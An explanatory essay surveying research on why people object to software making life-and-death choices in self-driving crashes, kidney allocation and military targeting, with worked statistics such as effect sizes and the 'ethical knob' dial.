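# Why people object to algorithms deciding who lives and dies

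## What decisions are meant and how people's objections are measured

The tunnel problem is a thought experiment about a self-driving car. The philosopher Jason Millar, who then taught robot ethics at Carleton University, set it out in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). The car is carrying one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road but trips and lies in the middle of the lane, just before the entrance. The car can either carry on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

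Fatal choices are decisions in which every option may leave someone dead, so whoever chooses also decides who bears the risk. Psychologists, computer scientists and pollsters have asked the public whether software should make such choices when driving cars, ranking patients for scarce treatments such as donor kidneys, and selecting targets for weapons. Most respondents object to handing the decision over entirely. Recurring reasons are that people doubt a machine understands the situation, want the person whose life is at stake to decide, and resist fixing one answer for everybody.

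An override button would not solve the tunnel problem because, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* notes, the passenger may have no time to react. Anyone choosing the outcome has to do so beforehand. A crash rule is an instruction, set in advance, for what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. A rule that owners or passengers choose for their own car is a personal ethics setting. A common rule applies to everyone, whether it governs cars or the order in which patients receive kidneys.

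### What the software does today

Published accounts of how self-driving cars work give little sign that cars on the road already carry a crash rule for cases like the tunnel. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists five principles around which Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, has built its software. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or force its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The last principle doesn't determine what the car should do in the tunnel, because the car can avoid the child only by crashing into the wall. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz told the newspaper that company simulations produced no accidents when every driver kept to the five principles, but that condition doesn't cover the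 behavior of a child who trips in the road.

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports that manufacturers generally say they program cars to be safe and do not program trolley problems, the philosophers' name for cases in which someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable collision. In Scientific American's *Driverless Cars Will Face Moral Dilemmas*, Ragunathan Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly says that a car calculates its course from its own speed, the speed of objects in its path, the weather and the state of the road. He doubts that this will ever amount to deciding who lives. But a car with no instruction for an unavoidable collision will still do something when one comes, as the Stanford article also points out. Its software may therefore determine whether a child or a passenger dies, even if nobody wrote a rule for that choice.

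The first global rules for fully driverless systems do not specify whom a car should hit. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show that it poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance in use. A competent human driver might make either choice in the tunnel, so the driving standard does not settle whom to hit.

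Real collisions with children also tend to raise a different question from the one in the thought experiment. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* discusses a Waymo robotaxi that struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo's account stressed how suddenly the child appeared. Koopman asks whether companies are entitled to call such crashes unavoidable, which comes before any question of choosing between victims.

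Kidney transplantation is different because it has an explicit common rule. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the national registry and writes the allocation policy. Software helps apply this human-written policy. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how computers match donors to patients and how scoring models estimate how much a transplant would help a given patient. Researchers have proposed going further by training a model on the public's judgements about who should receive a kidney, so that its rankings reflect them.

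Military software has come closest to making the decision itself. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write that autonomous drones and ground robots are an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia, and cite reports that the United States used AI to select targets for its air strikes on Iran in 2026. Selecting a target is a separate step from firing at it. A system may offer options to an officer, act once a person approves, or act without approval, and public opinion differs sharply between these arrangements.

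### Three questions and three objections

"Should a machine decide?" can mean several things, which surveys often don't separate. One question is what the choice should be, such as whether to save the child or the passenger, or patient A or patient B. Another is who or what should make the choice, such as a driver or a computer program. A third is who should write the rule that the decision follows, such as the passenger, the manufacturer or a legislature.

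Much of the best-known research is about what the choice should be. Visitors to the Moral Machine website see pairs of crash outcomes and pick one, on the assumption that the car will choose. Even in this kind of research, the wording of the question matters. In a study by Meder and colleagues, summarised in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), respondents said whether the car should stay in its lane or swerve in a specific case, and separately what general rule drivers should follow. More of them chose "never swerve" as a rule for autonomous cars than for human drivers. By contrast, Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), left open what the car would do and asked only whether a program or a human driver should decide.

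Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In an article for Carleton University, Millar imagines an engineer who proposes to poll the public on the tunnel problem and program every car with the majority's answer. Millar thinks this would be a mistake. The poll would show what most people want the car to do, but the engineer would still need a reason why the majority may choose for the rest.

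The difference between making a decision and writing the rule for it is easier to miss. A passenger might tell her car in advance to swerve. In the tunnel, the program picks the option, but it follows her instruction. If a survey asks her whether "an autonomous computer program" should make life-and-death decisions, she could reasonably answer yes or no. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) makes a related distinction between AI that checks whether people comply with moral rules and AI that makes moral decisions itself.

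The three common objections have different targets. People who doubt a machine's understanding are objecting to its judgement. People who want the affected person to decide are objecting to where the decision is made, and their objection applies to a human designer as much as to a computer. People who resist one answer for everybody are objecting to a uniform rule, and would object even if a committee of doctors had written it. Each objection, if it were someone's true reason, would disappear under different conditions.

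| Objection | Target | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine cannot understand the situation | The machine's judgement | A machine that understood the case |
| The person affected should decide | The place where the decision is made | A machine that followed the affected person's own instructions |
| Nobody should set one rule for everyone | The uniformity of the rule | A rule that differed between people |

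A passenger who claims self-determination claims the right to make the decisions that bear on her own life and death. A car that understood the tunnel problem as well as any human would give her no more say in those decisions. A personal ethics setting would give her a say, but it would also end uniformity, so a survey that finds support for such settings doesn't show whether people objected to uniformity or to the lack of self-determination. Crash rules that varied by country would help separate the two objections, because the rule would differ between people even though no passenger had chosen it.

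Some people would accept none of these remedies because they believe machines should not make fatal choices, whatever the results. Jungherr and colleagues call this principled opposition. They distinguish it from outcome-conditional opposition, which would weaken if people expected the machine to produce better results than a person.

### How researchers measure an objection

The simplest way to learn why people object is to let them answer in their own words. After Millar's article appeared, the Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies the ethics of robot design, put the tunnel problem to Robohub's readers, and a little over 110 of them replied. The poll, reported in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), asked separately how the car should react and who should determine its response. The group then sorted the written reasons into categories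 and counted them. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) classifies "my car, my decision" as a claim of ownership and puts appeals to the passenger's freedom to make life-and-death decisions in a separate category, which was the largest among those who wanted the passenger to decide.

Sorting answers into such categories takes judgement, and another reader might sort them differently. Keswani and colleagues guarded against this when they interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Two authors independently coded the transcripts, labelling both what participants said and how they, as coders, interpreted it. They then compared labels, discussed the differences, and worked with the other authors to group the labels into themes. Seventeen of the 20 participants favoured cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight.

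Permissibility ratings record people's objections as a score, without their reasons. In their first study, Bigman and Gray recruited 242 people online and randomly divided them into two groups. One group read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and the other read that an autonomous computer program would. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that this decider was appropriate, should be the one to decide, and should be forbidden from deciding. Agreement with the last item lowered the score. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80.

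Whether a gap of 1.53 points is large depends on how much people within each group disagree. Cohen's *d* takes this into account. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

In an invented example, one group rates a doctor's decision and averages 4.0, while another rates the same decision by a computer and averages 3.5. If the standard deviation in both groups is 1.0, then *d* = 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5, which psychologists call a medium effect. Many people in the computer group will still have given higher scores than people in the doctor group. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, the same half-point gap gives *d* = 2, and the two sets of scores overlap much less. In the driving study, the standard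 deviations were 0.74 for the human driver and 1.13 for the program, which pool to about 0.955, so *d* = 1.53 / 0.955 ≈ 1.60. By the usual convention, anything above 0.8 is large. *d* measures how much more acceptable participants found the human, so a large value doesn't mean they rejected the program outright. The program's average rating of 2.80 was just below the midpoint of the scale.

*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports ratings of 100 uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons received the lowest rating, 1.31. This score alone doesn't show how much of the objection is to the AI and how much is to launching nuclear weapons. If another group had rated a general in the same role, the difference between the two scores would measure the objection to the AI.

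Jungherr and colleagues instead varied the machine's role. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for them about six military uses of AI. Three involved lethal force and three did not, and within each set the AI either supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted autonomously. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, differences that a single question about "military AI" would not have shown.

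In a forced choice, respondents must pick one option from a short list. Moral Machine is by far the largest example. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports roughly forty million decisions from users in more than two hundred countries, with nine contrasts built into the scenarios, including passengers against pedestrians and old against young. Keswani and colleagues used the same format for kidney allocation and described each patient by six features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and expected years of life gained. In one comparison, 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A. The interviews revealed that some participants went by a single feature while others added up points, which the count alone does not show.

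The options people are given can also affect the result. Endeavors' *Machine Morality* reports that when Bigman asked people directly what they wanted, instead of making them choose between victims, they preferred cars that ignore gender, age and social status. Bigman and Gray also had people choose who should make a decision. They gave 100 people a case in which risky surgery might save a child from paralysis or kill him, and asked who should decide whether to operate. Four chose the computer system, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. A choice between only the doctor and the computer would have excluded that last answer.

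To study why ratings of humans and machines differ, researchers use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference runs through some third factor. Bigman and Gray tested whether mind perception was such a factor. Mind perception is how much people believe something can think, which psychologists call agency, and feel, which they call experience. In one of their studies, participants read about a drone strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb. The missile killed four children but not the suspect. Some participants read that Colonel Jones had made the decision, others that a computer system named CompNet had. The colonel's permissibility rating was 2.77 and CompNet's was 1.65, a gap of 1.12 points.

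Participants also rated the decider's agency, such as its ability to plan its actions, and its experience, such as its ability to feel fear. The analysis estimates how much less agency and experience people see in CompNet than in the colonel, and how much the permissibility rating rises with each extra point of either when the decider stays the same. For each factor, multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the gap attributed to it. Agency accounted for about 0.42 of the 1.12-point gap and experience for about 0.54. The remaining 0.16 was too small to distinguish from zero. The calculation assumes that seeing less mind in the machine lowers the rating, but the experiment can't confirm this because Bigman and Gray randomly assigned only the decider.

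## The objection that a machine cannot understand the situation

People who say that a machine cannot understand a life-or-death decision may mean that it lacks relevant facts, that it treats the person as an average case, that it feels nothing for them, or that it decides by adding up consequences. People often make these complaints together, but they need different evidence. Better data would reassure someone who worries about missing facts, but it would do little for someone who wants the decision-maker to feel something for the person whose life is at stake.

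The strongest version of the objection starts from how people build these systems. Designers must decide in advance what a system will register, such as the speed of an object in the road or how many years a patient has waited, but a fatal choice may depend on something none of them thought of. A human who learns of it can take it into account even though no rule mentions it, and can look for more information if something seems odd. A system built around a fixed list will proceed as if the new fact did not exist. This matters more here than in a bank's decision on a loan, because nobody can reverse a fatal decision.

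*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports this view from workshops held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. They thought AI would do mechanical tasks well and follow rigid criteria, but would be largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. The researchers coined the word "negotiability" for one thing participants found lacking, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. Because most participants had little experience of such systems, and the workshops took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, their answers are good evidence of what people imagine a machine to be like, but not of what current systems do.

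### A fact that nobody listed

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, either of whom may die without it. A program ranks them by giving each patient one point for every year of life a transplant should add, two for every year they have been waiting and three for every person who depends on them.

| | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Dependants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 + 6 + 3 = 21 |
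| Patient B | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 + 8 + 0 = 18 |

Patient A scores 21 and patient B scores 18, so the kidney goes to A. But A's brother is a match, has passed his medical tests and will give A one of his own kidneys next week. B has no donor. This doesn't change the scores, but most people who learned it would give the hospital's kidney to B, because then both patients get a transplant.

Changing the points would not help, because the rule depends on only three inputs, *f*(years gained, years waiting, dependants), and gives the same score to any two patients who match on all three. Patient A therefore gets the same score with or without a brother willing to donate, whatever the weights, even if a computer has learned them from millions of public judgements. If the right answer differs between the two cases, the rule will be wrong in one of them. The hospital can fix this case by adding a fourth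 input for living donors. But if the brother then falls ill, or admits that his family pressured him into donating, the rule will need another input.

Keswani and colleagues saw people run into the limits of such a list in their kidney interviews, held online between January and July 2024. The 20 participants differed in age, politics, education and experience of kidney disease. Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewers asked which facts about a patient should and should not count, presented three pairs of patients, and asked participants to explain their choices. They ended by asking whether AI could help medical professionals with these decisions.

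Two participants thought dependent children mattered only if they were young, but the descriptions gave the number of a patient's dependants without their ages. Another valued time on the waiting list but would have given priority to a newcomer with one year to live. Four said they needed more information to reach a firm judgement, and that it might change their minds. The researchers had based their choice of the six features on earlier studies of what people consider relevant.

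A system that reads ordinary prose can consider more than three or six numbers. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from the New York Times column The Ethicist to compare advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, with the columnist's own. The 187 participants, who included laypeople, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy, rated the two sources about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. This result counts against the view that a machine must give crude answers to moral questions. It does less to answer the worry about missing facts, because a letter to an advice column already contains whatever its writer thought relevant. The experiment compared advice on the facts as stated and did not test whether either adviser would have asked about missing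 ones, such as the existence of a brother.

### The patient as an average case

People fear that a system could have every relevant fact about a patient and still treat her as one more instance of a type. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI provider is less able than a human one to account for a person's own characteristics and circumstances. They first found that participants were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a comparable human, and would pay more to switch from the machine to the human than the other way round.

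*Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) reports a study in which participants repeatedly chose among three providers that differed in type (human or automated), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). A conjoint analysis of these choices estimated how much each attribute added to or subtracted from a provider's appeal. The averages were −29.78 for an automated provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price, so being automated counted for slightly more than accuracy and far more than price. But the standard deviation for provider type was 52.23, much larger than the average, so participants differed widely in how much it mattered to them, and some may well have preferred an automated provider.

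In later studies in the series, Longoni and colleagues found stronger resistance among people who saw themselves as more unusual. A mediation analysis suggested that uniqueness neglect linked the type of provider to people's reluctance. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human provider's decision, and when participants were considering care for somebody else.

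That last finding limits what uniqueness neglect can explain about life-and-death decisions. People answering a survey about ranking strangers for kidneys are considering care for somebody else, so they should feel little of this worry, yet they still object. Uniqueness neglect better explains why a patient would resent a program that ranked her than why the public objects to such programs.

The resistance was not absolute, either. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the studies, on skin-cancer screening, emergency triage and fitting a pacemaker. Participants had rated their preference between a human provider and an alternative from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the alternative. When the alternative was an AI with a slightly better record, the averages were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25.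 When its record was much better, they were 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, only that people count automation against a provider, and that enough extra accuracy can make up for it. Accuracy is easy to define in cancer screening, because the patient either has cancer or does not, but no later test will show whether patient A or patient B was the correct person to save.

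### A decider that feels nothing

One of the kidney interviewees said the scariest thing would be an AI that was no longer empathetic and no longer recognised that a person's life has value. Another also worried about empathy, and four of the 20 worried more generally about removing the human element. They may have been thinking of something like the lack of feeling that participants in Bigman and Gray's 2018 study saw in machines. On this view, a patient's death would not matter to a machine that feels nothing.

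Some of this impression comes from the label. Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde of the University of Würzburg, working with Florian Reis of the drug company Pfizer, gave more than 2,000 people identical medical advice and varied the stated author. People who believed that an AI was involved rated the advice as less empathetic and less reliable, according to MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice* and M3 India. Since the advice was identical, its wording cannot have caused the difference. An objector could reply that a doctor who gives this advice may care what happens to the patient, and that they want the decision to come from someone who does, whatever its wording.

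Caring also has a practical use, because it can make people look for facts that nobody listed. A doctor who dreads sending a patient home to die has a motive to check the file again, or to ring the family and discover the brother. But people sympathise more readily with some patients than with others. Some interviewees worried that they favoured patients with children because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI would be more objective.

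### Adding up consequences

People also object to how a machine reaches its answer. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* that people expect algorithms to choose whatever should produce the most of some measurable outcome, regardless of what else is at stake. Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Many people reject it in practice because they think some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results.

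Dietvorst and Bartels asked 707 people how a health insurer's employee and its algorithm would each make one of seven decisions. Participants rated the algorithm 0.83 points more likely than the employee to maximise on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for every decision. Another 706 people imagined that their insurer had handed one of these decisions to an algorithm. They were most inclined to change insurer when the algorithm decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine, and they also found maximising least acceptable for that decision. They minded least when it chose which customers should receive advertisements.

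Two further studies, with 201 and 405 participants, included a life-or-death decision about which of two groups a helicopter should rescue from a severe flood. The other five decisions ranged from restoring electricity after a storm to handing out coupons. The researchers told participants that the person and the algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. Even so, the more a type of decision touched participants' moral convictions, the more they preferred the person. This held for nearly three-quarters of the participants whose answers varied enough to test.

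The last experiment came closest to separating people's reactions to the machine from their reactions to its method. About 1,600 people read that either a new employee or a new algorithm would decide which medicines the insurer covered. Half also read that the employee or algorithm would be trained to maximise concrete measures of outcomes. All participants then rated how likely they were to switch insurer, from 1 (no) to 5 (yes).

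| Decider | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training a human to maximise raised the average objection by 0.56 points, compared with 0.17 for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to maximise. The gap between human and algorithm shrank from 0.81 to 0.42, so about half of the extra objection to the algorithm remained when both had the same instructions. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect a human to keep other considerations in mind even after this training. An insurer is also a poor test case because the description did not specify which outcomes the company would maximise, and some participants may have assumed profit. People might object less to a hospital that maximised the number of survivors.

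People also distrust humans who calculate about lives. An article from the Oxford Martin School describes nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants, which Everett, Pizarro and Crockett published in 2016. In one of the dilemmas, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Participants put more trust in people who refused to sacrifice one person than in people who chose by consequences, and they entrusted those who refused with more money in an economic game. But people who would sacrifice one to save many, and said they found the choice difficult, were trusted as much as those who refused.

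This exception suggests that people want a sign that the decider felt the pull of the other option, and that the arithmetic alone does not put them off. One kidney interviewee gave such a sign after choosing patient A: "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another welcomed a computer that could do the "cold math" so that they would not have to feel guilty. Handing over the choice for that reason removes the discomfort that leads other people to trust a decider.

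More recent studies find similar distrust of AI advisers. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect AI advisers to favour the greatest overall benefit and distrust advisers who do. According to Medical Economics, participants trusted both human and AI advisers more when the advisers kept to moral rules, especially where the harm was direct. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extends the comparison to 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still shifted their own judgements towards the AI's advice, most of all when it recommended following a rule. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, one participant wrote "He only sees the end goal" about a robot adviser.

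Studies that ask people to judge a machine's choice, but not whether they trust the machine, have conflicting results. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites three in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people thought the same utilitarian decision was more moral when a human made it. Someone could, without contradiction, think a robot should save the larger group and still not want a robot in charge. That would explain the first set of results but not the second.

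### Why people want a human to take the final decision

Thirteen of the 20 kidney interviewees thought AI could be useful. Some wanted it to filter patients by criteria humans had already set, or to carry out a strategy experts had chosen. Five hoped it would be objective or impartial, and three hoped it would be free of human bias. Four worried about errors, and two about bias against marginalised groups. The hope and the worry about bias can both be right, because a program can be unaffected by whether a patient reminds the doctor of her father and still reproduce an unfair pattern in the records its designers used.

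Keswani and colleagues write that most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, but identify only six who said so. Even people who saw the flaws in human judgement and hoped that AI would reduce them still trusted the qualifications of medical experts. One participant said that an AI did not share their thought process and so might rank patients by different priorities.

Giving a human the final say removed the objection in the 2019 experiments on medical AI but not in the Würzburg study, where people trusted the advice less even when they could assume that a doctor had given it with an AI's help. The researchers' practical advice also mixes two things a human might do, which are to check the decision and to make it more acceptable. In a summary by NYU Stern, Bonezzi recommends that physicians "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations. Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst and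 Bartels teach, suggests giving a human the final say in clearly moral decisions partly because the outcome will feel more acceptable. If a doctor endorses the ranking of 21 to 18, she makes it more acceptable, but patient B still doesn't get a kidney. She can help B only if she is able to find out about the brother and has the authority to overrule the score.

### Human deciders miss things too

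The comparison so far has assumed a doctor who thinks to ask about brothers, but at the end of a long shift she may not ask. According to the Oxford Martin School article, machines do not tire, do not hate an enemy and are not subject to human cognitive biases. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, attribute resistance to medical AI partly to the difficulty of understanding algorithms and partly to people's illusion that they understand how human doctors decide. A patient may call the program a black box without noticing that she doesn't know how her doctor decides either.

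The kidney interviews themselves supply evidence of inconsistency. Four participants changed their opinions as they talked, some of them about whether a feature they had dismissed should count after all. Two of the three pairs of patients came from earlier research by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people gave different answers when they saw the same pair at different times. The interviewees also disagreed with one another. In one comparison, 12 chose patient A and 8 chose patient B. If a hospital drew two of these people at random, the probability that they would disagree is

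2 × (12/20) × (8/19) ≈ 0.51

These cases were deliberately hard, and a panel of doctors might agree more often. But when opinion is this divided, who receives the kidney depends heavily on who decides.

Judging case by case can also be unfair even when every judge is conscientious. In a hospital that lets its doctors consider anything they learn, one patient might explain that she looks after a disabled neighbour, and her doctor moves her up the list. Another patient does the same for his neighbour, but he speaks through an interpreter and nobody asks, so he isn't moved up. The three-input rule leaves out this kind of care, so it misses something real about each patient but treats the two alike.

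Pezzo and Beckstead cite reviews from 1989 to 2000 in which statistical formulas were more accurate than human experts in most comparisons. That supports using a formula to estimate how many years a transplant will add. It doesn't show how to weigh a year of life against having a dependant, because no outcome can prove that weighting right or wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, accordingly propose a machine that advises instead of deciding. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and would work from the user's own principles and values. A doctor could use it to check whether she had treated two similar patients differently, though each patient's fate would still depend on what she had been able to find out.

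Human fallibility therefore weakens the objection but does not answer it, because the program still lacks a fact it needs, however many mistakes tired doctors make. Doctors will sometimes overlook the brother, while the three-input rule will overlook every patient's willing relatives until somebody changes it. Once the rule is corrected, the change applies to every later patient, and a hospital cannot expect the same consistency from reminding its doctors to ask.

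People seem to see the advantage of a machine's consistency when the rule is already settled. Across the five studies in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants rated AI above humans at upholding existing moral rules because they thought humans, unlike AI, might have ulterior motives. The research concerns consumers' views of companies, so it may not apply to kidney allocation. If it does, people could accept a program that applies the hospital's ranking to every patient, including the surgeon's cousin, and still object to one that decides when a patient's circumstances justify an exception.

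## The objection that the person affected should decide

Some people think the decision was never the hospital's to make, and they would still object if the program knew about patient A's brother and every other fact bearing on who should get the kidney. They are claiming a right to self-determination, which nobody else acquires by being wise or well informed. An adult can refuse an operation that would very probably save her, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if she recovers. The claim is hard to dispute when hers is the only life at stake, but in the tunnel case two lives are at stake.

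### Millar's comparison with medicine

In his Robohub article on the tunnel problem, Jason Millar argues that the passenger should decide because the problem has no correct answer. A very old driver might always sacrifice herself for a child, a devoted animal lover might steer into the wall to spare a deer, and most people might never swerve. Millar considers all of these choices reasonable. A manufacturer that builds one of these choices into every car therefore treats a matter of personal conviction as an engineering problem with a solution.

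Millar argues that whether a car should sacrifice its passenger is an end-of-life decision for that passenger, and in medicine patients make such decisions themselves. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether staff should attempt resuscitation if her heart stops. Except in very special circumstances, a doctor who overrides the patient is guilty of paternalism, because he takes a deeply personal choice away from her. Millar calls the equivalent in cars "paternalism by design", and argues that engineers' skill at building a car doesn't give them the authority to decide what its passenger should die for.

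Even if a manufacturer happened to install the rule a passenger would have chosen, she would still have a complaint, because no one asked her. A patient would have the same complaint if her doctor guessed correctly that she didn't want resuscitation but never asked her.

Buying a car might count as consent to how it behaves in a crash. One respondent to the poll that accompanied Millar's article suggested that people already make a moral choice when they prefer one manufacturer's car to another's. But buyers can only make that choice if manufacturers publish different crash rules, and manufacturers generally say they don't write any. Someone who hails a robotaxi has even less choice, because they take whichever car arrives.

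Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, challenges the common view that devices are morally neutral and that only their designers and users are open to moral judgement. A proxy decides on another person's behalf, as a relative may for an unconscious patient. If a device can act as a moral proxy, a car that swerves carries out somebody's moral choice, and it makes sense to ask whose choice it should be.

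Millar thinks designers should follow a rule like the one doctors use, presuming consent to minor matters and seeking it for serious ones. A choice between the passenger's life and a child's would clearly be serious enough to require the passenger's input. Asking for input on every possible crash, however, would make the cars very hard to design and delay the fall in road deaths that he expects from them.

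### How a personal ethics setting would work

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a dial that would let passengers make this choice in advance by selecting one of three modes. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passenger to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passenger. In impartial mode, it gives every life equal importance and minimises the number of deaths.

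When a collision is unavoidable, the dial matters only if the passenger may die. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and its passenger is safe either way, it takes the course that kills fewer people, whatever the setting. In the tunnel, the car hits the wall in altruistic mode and the child in egoistic mode. Impartial mode produces a tie, so the car also needs a default that favours the passenger, favours the child or picks at random. The passenger could change the setting for a particular journey, for instance when she had a child on board.

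Real collisions usually involve risks instead of certain deaths, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial that turns continuously. Its position, *x*, is the weight of the passenger's life on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1 − *x* is the weight of the other person's. If *p* is the probability that swerving kills the passenger and *q* is the probability that going straight kills the other person, the car compares two expected losses:

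loss from swerving = *x* × *p*

loss from going straight = (1 − *x*) × *q*

It then takes the option with the smaller loss.

| Weight of passenger's life (*x*) | Risk to passenger from swerving (*p*) | Risk to other person from going straight (*q*) | Loss from swerving | Loss from going straight | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
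| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |

The second and third rows describe the same accident with different settings. A passenger who values her own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's (0.6 against 0.4) spares herself a 50% risk of death by exposing the stranger to a 70% risk. In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should accept this, and leave each legal system to decide how far a setting may favor the passenger. If the dial allowed an illegal setting, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger.

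Rearranging the two losses shows where the car's behaviour changes. It goes straight whenever

*x* > *q* / (*p* + *q*)

In the tunnel both deaths are certain, so *p* and *q* are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A passenger who sets the dial to 0.51 therefore gets the same decision there as one who sets it to 0.99. The two settings can lead to different decisions when the risks are unequal. If the law capped *x* at 0.6, for example, a car could accept a pedestrian's certain death only if the chance that swerving would kill its passenger were more than 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%.

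The proposal also has a legal attraction. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity, which can excuse a person who harms someone else as the only way to escape a serious danger. A human driver who goes straight in the tunnel could use it. A programmer who wrote the same choice into the software months earlier was never in danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers him. Contissa and colleagues think it could cover a passenger who set the dial, because her own life is at stake. She might still owe damages to the child's family, and insurers would presumably charge more for egoistic settings.

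*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) quotes a report in which the manufacturer Nuro points out that a vehicle without passengers can put the safety of people outside it above its contents. Such a vehicle doesn't need a dial, because Nuro can fix that rule without overriding any passenger's claim to decide.

### What Robohub's readers wanted

Open Roboethics' *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* reports a poll in which 93 men and 20 women chose to take part. Asked what the car should do if they were inside it, 64% said it should go straight and kill a child, and 36% said it should swerve and kill them instead. Almost half (48%) found the question easy, with similar shares in each group.

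Robohub published the respondents' reasons a week later. Among people who wanted the car to go straight, the most common reason was that the child was at fault for being in the road (32%). Another 20% said a car should always put its passenger first, and one wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." A further 13% thought people wouldn't buy cars that might sacrifice them, which would leave society worse off. Among people who wanted the car to swerve, the most common reason was altruism (36%). Another 14% said the child had more years to live, 11% said they would not want to live with the guilt, and 11% thought passengers accept a kind of "risk contract" by getting into the car.

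When asked who should decide how the car responds, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer. The percentages in the last column below are shares of the reasons given for each choice.

| Who should decide | Share of respondents | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 44% | Freedom to make life-and-death decisions (55%), distrust of the technology (14%), being the most affected (12%), ownership of the car (10%) |
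| Lawmakers | 33% | Impartiality (30%), democratic legitimacy (27%), uniform rules (27%), a legal matter and so their job (12%) |
| Manufacturer or designer | 12% | Expertise (63%), distrust of lawmakers (13%) |

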